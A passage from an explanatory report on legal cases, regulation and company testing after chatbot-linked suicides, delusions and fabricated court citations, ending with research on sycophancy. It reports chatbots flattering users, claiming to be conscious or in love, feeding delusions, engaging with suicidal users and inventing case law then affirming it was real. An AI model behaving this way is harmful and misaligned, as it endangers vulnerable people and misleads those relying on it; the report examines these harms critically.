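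Much of the rest of the complaint comes from earlier outside reports. Citing press reports and former employees' public remarks, the family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The allegations may be true, but repeating them in a lawsuit adds no evidence until the people involved testify.

### OpenAI's defence

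In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that a full reading of Adam's chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

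OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". According to the company's filing, quoted in Carrier Management (2025), he told ChatGPT in the weeks before his death that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. OpenAI added that he had got information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI system.

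Finally, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The terms forbid people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. They also forbid users from bypassing its safeguards, which OpenAI says he did.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Edelson called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". The Decoder noted that an OpenAI developer had recently described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned", though this general remark about the model doesn't settle what happened in this case.

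The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, and the family will need to answer it at trial. It doesn't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, because the legal test is whether the product was a substantial factor in the death, and a death can have several substantial factors. A bad reply may also do the most harm to someone who is already vulnerable.

The argument from the terms of use looks weaker. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it plainly expected some people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide whatever the terms said. A teenager in crisis is unlikely to check the terms first. Under product law, companies are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee.

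The count of more than 100 referrals could help either side. It suggests that one safeguard worked often, which makes it harder to portray ChatGPT as only encouraging Adam. But it also means that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and continued the conversation each time. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. Some of ChatGPT's mentions were probably in its referrals to help, so the total doesn't show how often it said something harmful. Both sides have the transcripts, so experts could classify every reply and largely settle what ChatGPT told him. As with the reported delusions, that wouldn't establish what he would have done without the chatbot.

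| Subject | Established | Alleged | What discovery or trial could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on self-harm | OpenAI changed its published guidelines in May 2024 and February 2025 | It did so to increase use of ChatGPT | Why it changed them, and whether the changes affected its replies to Adam |
| Automated flags | OpenAI has a system that can score messages for self-harm | It flagged 377 of Adam's messages and OpenAI did nothing | Whether the flags existed at the time, and who or what could have acted on them |
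| Testing of GPT-4o | OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024 | Altman overruled staff who asked for more time | Which tests OpenAI skipped or shortened, and what the others found |
| Adam's death | He died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT | The family says ChatGPT contributed, and OpenAI says it did not cause the death | Whether its replies were a substantial factor |

### The coordinated cases in California

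Seven more plaintiffs, including Brooks and Irwin, sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases together with the Raines', and Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). With later additions, the order covered 12 cases. The combined proceeding is called JCCP 5431.

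OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. A single proceeding would save OpenAI from arguing the same points in several courts, but the Raines, who had the oldest case, might have to wait for the others to catch up. The order slowed the cases at first. Until a permanent judge took over, neither side could ask the court to force the other to hand over documents, and OpenAI could not continue trying to have claims dismissed. The two sides still had to negotiate over documents they had already requested.

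In the longer run, coordinating the cases could make discovery more productive. The plaintiffs wrote to the court that the cases involved the same company and even the same version of the same product. They expected to go through terabytes of data and question many OpenAI employees. The same records about GPT-4o's design would bear on every case, so a family that could not afford to search them alone would benefit from the work of other plaintiffs' lawyers.

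In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers that he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. Microsoft was also a defendant by then. The San Francisco Focal reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. Schulman does not appear to have announced a trial date or decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and no major internal OpenAI document seems to have become public through the case.

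OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgment while the facts emerged in court, because early filings often leave out important circumstances. That request is fair for the allegations, but OpenAI already has its own test results and meeting minutes, and it could publish some of them without waiting for a judge.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas he had not asked about, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he said he was suicidal. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). OpenAI had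 retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so if the allegations about his last weeks are true, the problem was not confined to that model.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her death is the subject of a state case, and his estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal case to wait, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). The two courts may therefore examine many of the same conversations and reach different conclusions about them.

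OpenAI has also argued that it had no duty to the victim in a case where a user harmed someone else. A woman is suing the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. To test whether OpenAI could have known, a court would need to find out what the company's systems had detected in his conversations.

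A California stalking case shows how quickly a court can obtain such records. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. A judge soon ordered the company to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs were not released to the public. Unlike the Raines, who could search their son's devices, the woman had no other way to see what ChatGPT had told the man.

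### The suit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Jonathan had died by suicide the previous October after weeks of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini presented itself as a conscious being who was in love with him, drew him into imaginary secret missions, and finally led him to believe that he could join it by dying. According to the complaint, Jonathan went armed to a site near Miami's airport on one mission, which would mean the conversations also put other people at risk.

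Google said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It also said that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but acknowledged that its models are not perfect. This defence resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case and leaves a similar gap, because a chatbot can tell a man that it is software and then resume its role as his wife in the next message, and he may believe whichever statement he prefers. The jury would need to see the order of the messages as well as the number of warnings.

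The Gavalas case makes it harder to blame these deaths on a fault in one company's model. However, the law firm Edelson represents both the Gavalas and Raine families, so similarities between the complaints partly reflect how one firm builds a case.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June and also wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to its attorney general's complaint.

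The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and has given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They also object to the company's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

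A state suing over deception usually has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. Unlike a bereaved family, it does not usually have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. The most useful evidence would be a gap between what OpenAI told parents and what its own tests had found, so state lawsuits may be better than the families' at bringing test results to light. States can also afford long cases and are less likely than a grieving family to need an early settlement.

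There is less independent evidence than the number of suits suggests. The eight states share outside lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix note. The states also rely on whistleblowers' accounts and OpenAI's admissions, which were already public. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that 42 attorneys general had joined the comparable litigation against Meta in 2023.

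OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company. OpenAI added some of the protections after the Raines sued, so they are better evidence of what ChatGPT does now than of whether OpenAI's earlier claims were true.

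### Invented legal cases

Judges have also encountered one chatbot harm in their own courtrooms. In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, filed a brief that cited several court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research. A language model produces likely sequences of words, so it can write a convincing case name, date and page number whether or not the case exists.

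Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions that Mata's lawyers had cited, so Judge Kevin Castel in New York ordered Mata's side to produce them. They submitted extracts that ChatGPT had also fabricated. Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He faulted the lawyers for not checking ChatGPT's output and for standing by the cases after others questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

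Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with invented material of this kind. By the spring of 2026 it held more than 1,000 cases. Many involve people representing themselves, who may have no other legal help and know less about how to check a citation. The true number must be higher, since the database includes only inventions that a court noticed and wrote about.

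Courts could identify fabricated citations quickly because they are easy to check. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up each case, but nobody can look up whether a conversation deepened someone's despair. Responsibility has also fallen on different people in the two kinds of case. In *Mata* and the many cases like it, judges have punished the person who filed the document, because lawyers have a duty to check what they submit to a court. A judge can do that without asking the chatbot's developer anything, so these decisions reveal very little about what developers knew or how they had tested for the problem.

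## How outside reports became company tests and legal duties

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its systems had sometimes "not behave[d] as intended in sensitive situations". The first problem it listed was that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI had already promised tests for sycophancy that May. By late 2026 it also had parental controls, a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and tests for emotional reliance and delusions, and several American states had laws on companion chatbots.

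### Sycophancy tests after the April update

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores on 7 August 2025, just over three months after users complained about the flattering update. In one test, each model responded to a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052; lower scores mean less sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B test of the April update had not looked for flattery. Its early A/B tests of GPT-5 improved on this by checking the conversations themselves for sycophancy. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

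Later sycophancy scores are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, covers disallowed content, simulated mental health conversations, attempts to bypass safeguards, health and factual errors, but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can't use the card to check whether the newer models flatter people more than GPT-5 did.

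### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the first estimates of how many users might be in trouble.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
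| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together because the same person may appear in more than one.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then used a detection system to find matching conversations. The system doesn't diagnose anyone. Because these conversations are rare, its errors can affect the estimates substantially.

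A detector's errors could turn a true rate of 0.03% into a published figure of 0.07%. If 300 people in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them will flag 270. If it also wrongly flags four in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 400 people, for a total of 670, or roughly 0.07%. A detector that missed many cases could instead make the published figure too low. OpenAI explained this trade-off and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it did not give the detector's error rates.

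The company also reported large improvements from an update to GPT-5 on 3 October. It measured them in three ways.

| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests, August version → October version | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
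| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were due to chance, so a new model would usually score higher on the same cases even if it were no better. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to judge its replies, so a mistaken idea of a good reply would have affected both.

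The judgments of psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies, are a better check. These clinicians found smaller gains, although they compared the update with an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so there was often no settled answer to what ChatGPT should have written.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes both test sets as new, and OpenAI had to run them retrospectively on the August model. The system card for GPT-5.1, released in November, lists them as part of the safety review before deployment. Emotional reliance thus moved from research into the release process in about six months, though this didn't establish what score would stop a release.

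### A release despite a worse score

One of these tests was important to the August 2026 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed simulated conversations in which a difficult user adapts to the chatbot's replies. Graders check every reply, so a dangerous message halfway through counts against the model even if it recommends a crisis line at the end of the conversation.

On the self-harm version of this test, 96.7% of replies from the model then used in ChatGPT complied with OpenAI's policies. The two models that replaced it, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 90.1% and 91.1%. Sol therefore broke the rules in 9.9% of its replies, three times the previous model's 3.3%. OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant but still released the models.

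Its reason was that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The decision has some merit, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and Sol still did better than the version of ChatGPT's model from May, which had scored 85.2%. The trials also measured bad replies rather than users' approval.

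But a trial needs to be very large to detect a change in something so rare. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI had estimated, 100,000 messages will include about 50 with such signs. Suppose the old model answers one of those badly and the new one answers three badly. The rate has tripled, but a difference of two replies could easily be chance. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the trial could have detected a real decline.

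The August 2026 review included the self-harm test, but a significant fall in the score did not by itself stop the release, even though OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to block launches over bad behaviour. The test was therefore not strictly launch-blocking, unless OpenAI had set a lower pass mark that it did not publish.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test that is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow their data to be used, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated system then counts the replacements that break OpenAI's rules. The test predicted that unacceptable mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A considerable advantage of this method is that nobody has to invent a suitable scenario. However, because the older model wrote the earlier replies, the test can't show whether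 the new model would lead someone into a delusion over several weeks.

In September, the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. OpenAI also tested it on conversations that reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole. Some of these tests included a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. Such a safeguard could respond to the kind of gradual increase in warning signs that the Raines allege OpenAI ignored.

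### Parental controls and age limits

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the parent knows the teenager uses ChatGPT and the teenager accepts the link.

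Age prediction partly addresses this. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether account holders were under 18 from signals such as how old their accounts were and when they used them. Users the system classifies as minors get stricter protections, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age. The system will also classify some minors as adults. Setting it to err towards treating users as minors would reduce those mistakes, but it would mean asking more adults for a selfie or an identity document.

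On 6 August 2026, OpenAI published its first separate test results for under-18s. Its Sol model gave acceptable replies in 98.7% of difficult self-harm cases but only 80.8% of those about eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the previous model. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits on dangerous and sexual material for users aged 13 to 17. It also extended parents' alerts to eating disorders and barred the chatbot from suggesting that it had feelings for the user.

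Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for children, soon tested the teen version. In October its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play as promised. But the testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

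OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Repeating the tests on accounts linked several weeks earlier would largely resolve this disagreement. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis would want to know that the alerts don't work yet. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so its funding gives it no obvious reason to be harsh.

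Character.AI went further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The company said it was responding partly to news reports and regulators' questions. It first limited the chats to two hours a day and then lowered the limit, which gave teenagers attached to its characters a few weeks to adjust. Teenagers could still create videos and stories with the characters. The ban removed the risk of a harmful conversation only for users whose age the company judged correctly.

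Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters revealed the company's rules on romantic conversations with children. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant.

Most people in the reported delusion cases were adults, so these protections leave them out. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can turn off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That is too strong, because some of the teen limits, such as those on sexual or violent fiction, would reasonably annoy adults. But adults seem to have little to lose if a chatbot stops implying that it is conscious.

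### What other developers test and publish

Anthropic, which requires users of its Claude app to be adults, published test results in December 2025 for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. This gap between single messages and longer conversations supports OpenAI's concern about long exchanges, and a developer that tested only single messages would have missed most of the problem. Anthropic also publishes results on sycophancy and has released an automated tool that others can use to test models for it.

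Google's published tests fit these harms less well. In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its frontier safety framework, while OpenAI had removed the same broad subject from its own framework that April. But Google's threshold applies to models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. One man's belief that Gemini is his wife would not normally meet that threshold. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares the model with its predecessor on general content safety and tone, but gives no separate scores for delusions or emotional reliance.

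Meta has described its restrictions on teenagers' conversations in some detail but does not seem to have published comparable scores. Parents can therefore see what Meta says its chatbots should refuse but have little evidence of how often the chatbots do so. The companies also design and grade their own tests, so readers can't directly compare a score of 86% at Anthropic with one of 90% at OpenAI.

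### Regulators and the first laws

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits, approved characters and made money from users' engagement. It used its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect a company of breaking the law. It does not seem to have published its findings.

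In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. This investigation could lead to a lawsuit, while the 2025 inquiry was meant to gather information.

The first American law specifically about companion chatbots and suicide took effect in New York on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

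California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. There are exceptions for customer service and some other narrow uses, but the definition is wide enough that it probably covers ChatGPT. The law's main requirements are:

- An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services, and must publish the details.
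- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI.
- Users whom the operator knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- The operator must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.
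- From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family does not have to put a dollar amount on the harm, but it still has to show that a violation caused an injury.

SB 243 has some weak points. A count of referrals to crisis services doesn't show how many people were at risk, because one person can receive many. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a company may avoid them by never checking ages and may take on more responsibility if it predicts them. A chatbot could also tell a child that it loves them without breaking the rule on sexual content.

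Other laws cover particular uses. Illinois has barred companies from offering AI as therapy since August 2025, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The federal Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. None of these American laws requires a company to test a general chatbot for sycophancy or for reinforcing delusions. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a warning letter asking them to test for both before release, but the letter did not create a new law.

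### Whether a suicide is a reportable incident

California and New York also have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to the state. Even a death linked to ChatGPT usually would not count as one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations over a year, they would not meet this definition because they would not be a single incident.

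Another category, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", has no minimum number of victims. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but legislators probably had in mind a model that its developer could no longer direct or stop, and OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o at any time. A family's lawyer could still argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide against its instructions. The two remaining categories concern stolen or altered models and models that deceive their developers, so they don't cover such suicides.

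New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's, so the two laws very likely treat a single suicide the same way.

European rules are much broader. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, among other outcomes. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for these models, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, gives companies 10 days to report after learning that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, which the code says may be mental. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google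 have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

A suicide or a hospital stay for delusions after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable in the EU. Under the code, companies should also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases, which gives outside reports a formal role. The main difficulty is causation. A company has to report when it establishes or suspects a causal link, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A developer that sincerely rejects every such claim might report very little, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the reports are not generally public. It is also unclear how the duty applies to deaths outside the EU.

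### From first report to test and law

The table uses OpenAI's tests where possible because OpenAI has published the most about its tests. The dates are publication dates, so the company may have begun some tests earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that any of these tests has stopped a release.

| Harm | Early prominent outside report | First published company test after it | First specific legal duty in the United States |
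|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | April 2025: ChatGPT users | August 2025 (3 months) | None |
| Emotional reliance | February 2023: Replika users | October 2025 (2 years 8 months) | Partial: break reminders for known minors, California, January 2026 |
| Chatbot-related delusions | June 2025: The New York Times | October 2025 (4 months) | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | October 2024: Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies | October 2025, for long conversations (12 months); OpenAI already had simpler tests | New York, November 2025 |
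| Sexual or romantic talk with children | August 2025: Reuters on Meta | August 2026, OpenAI's under-18 tests (12 months) | California, January 2026, for sexually explicit content only |
| Faked sexual images | December 2017: Motherboard | Unclear for xAI, which restricted Grok in January 2026 | Removal by platforms, May 2026; some states had already penalised people who shared them |

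## What researchers and developers had already foreseen

Researchers had described most of these harms before users, reporters or families did, and developers' own staff had described several. Some of the warnings were decades old. But users, reporters and families were often the first to show that a harm had happened to particular people.

### Warnings about attachment

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program usually considered the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for a keyword in each sentence and rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule. If a user typed "I am very unhappy these days", it could recognise "I am" and ask how long the user had been very unhappy these days. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask about almost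 anything without seeming ignorant. Users credited the program with knowledge and insight it did not have.

Weizenbaum noted in the same paper that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He added that "a certain danger lurks there", a line quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program. But he worried that people would trust a computer's judgment, not that they would grow fond of it.

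*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), published a year later, contains the well-known story about attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She typed a few sentences to it, then asked him to leave the room. At the time, Weizenbaum told the story as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion of understanding.

Joseph Weizenbaum presented his experience with the chatbot ELIZA as a warning in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his conclusion that very short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He seems to have meant the belief that the program understood them, rather than psychosis.

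One anecdote can't show how common such attachment was or whether it harmed the secretary. Berry and Ciston (2024), who research ELIZA's history, found signs that someone had tidied up the program's most famous conversation before publication. They wondered whether the secretary was a composite of several people, but later became fairly sure of her name. Weizenbaum's contemporaries disagreed about the danger. Several psychiatrists urged him to develop ELIZA for therapy, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. People still disagree in much the same way about companion chatbots.

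In 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more specific warning in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. In one example, an anxious, sad user asks for a therapist or a friend, and a chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. The researchers noted that people respond socially to a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is not human, as Weizenbaum's secretary apparently did. They also warned that companies could use what people confide to create addictive products, and that chatbots might encourage excessive use, as some video recommendation systems do.

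The researchers labelled each of their 21 risks "observed" or "anticipated". They labelled these two risks "anticipated", meaning that no one had yet established how likely they were. Replika had been available for several years by then, but the researchers left out risks that depend on specific applications.

In April 2024, a year after the distress over Replika's update, Google DeepMind returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024). The paper warned of a possible future of "heightened dependence on technology, loneliness and disorientation". It also identified an "evaluation gap": developers mostly tested models in isolation rather than studying their interactions with users. Such tests can measure how often a model claims to have feelings, for example, but not whether a lonely user has stopped phoning friends. Nineteen months later, Google's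 published results for Gemini 3 Pro still had this gap.

### Emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* contained the clearest warning from a developer about its own product. The company published it on 8 August 2024, three months after launching the model and a year before users protested its removal. During early testing, OpenAI had noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless to the company, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods.

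OpenAI also wrote that people might come to need less human contact, which could help those who were lonely but damage healthy relationships. It added that remembering personal details could make a model both a compelling product and a cause of dependence. The Raines later made a similar argument about GPT-4o's memory in their lawsuit.

The same document shows that OpenAI did more about a risk it was ready to test. Testers had found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI built a detector that compared the model's speech with a set of approved voices and stopped the conversation if they didn't match. In internal tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI reported no test results or safeguards for emotional reliance, and said only that it intended to study the subject further.

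Some of this difference is reasonable. Software can recognise the wrong voice within seconds, whereas reliance may take months to develop, and researchers had no agreed way to measure it. But the document set no deadline for the promised study of the product and did not specify what result would lead OpenAI to change it. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not include emotional reliance among the four kinds of risk that could lead the company to hold back a model: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously.

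*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, published in February 2025, compared GPT-4o with models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. More than half of the messages from each of the four models validated the user. Researchers had therefore measured frequent validation in GPT-4o two months before users complained about its flattery, though GPT-4o was not unusual in this respect and some validation is harmless.

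OpenAI also studied reliance, as it had promised, in the trial with MIT published in March and in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). But this research was still not part of its release process in May, when OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. It said such use had not been "a primary focus" a year earlier. The company had evidently foreseen the kind of harm but not how many people might be exposed to it.

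### Research on sycophancy before 2025

Researchers had studied sycophancy more thoroughly than attachment. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues mentioned a narrow form of sycophancy, the "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who introduces a harmful stereotype.

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured sycophancy more broadly. They gave models a short biography of an imaginary user, such as a political conservative or liberal, followed by a question on which such groups tend to disagree. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's likely view. Training on human preferences did not remove the tendency.

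Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, looked for the cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they tested several companies' chatbots on more realistic tasks, such as commenting on a text the user claimed to like or dislike. The chatbots were consistently sycophantic. All had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers examined a set of feedback that Anthropic had collected.

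Each item in the set contained two replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a person had preferred. The researchers compared the replies on 23 features, such as whether each was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature affects a choice when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the model is:

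P(person prefers reply A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃))

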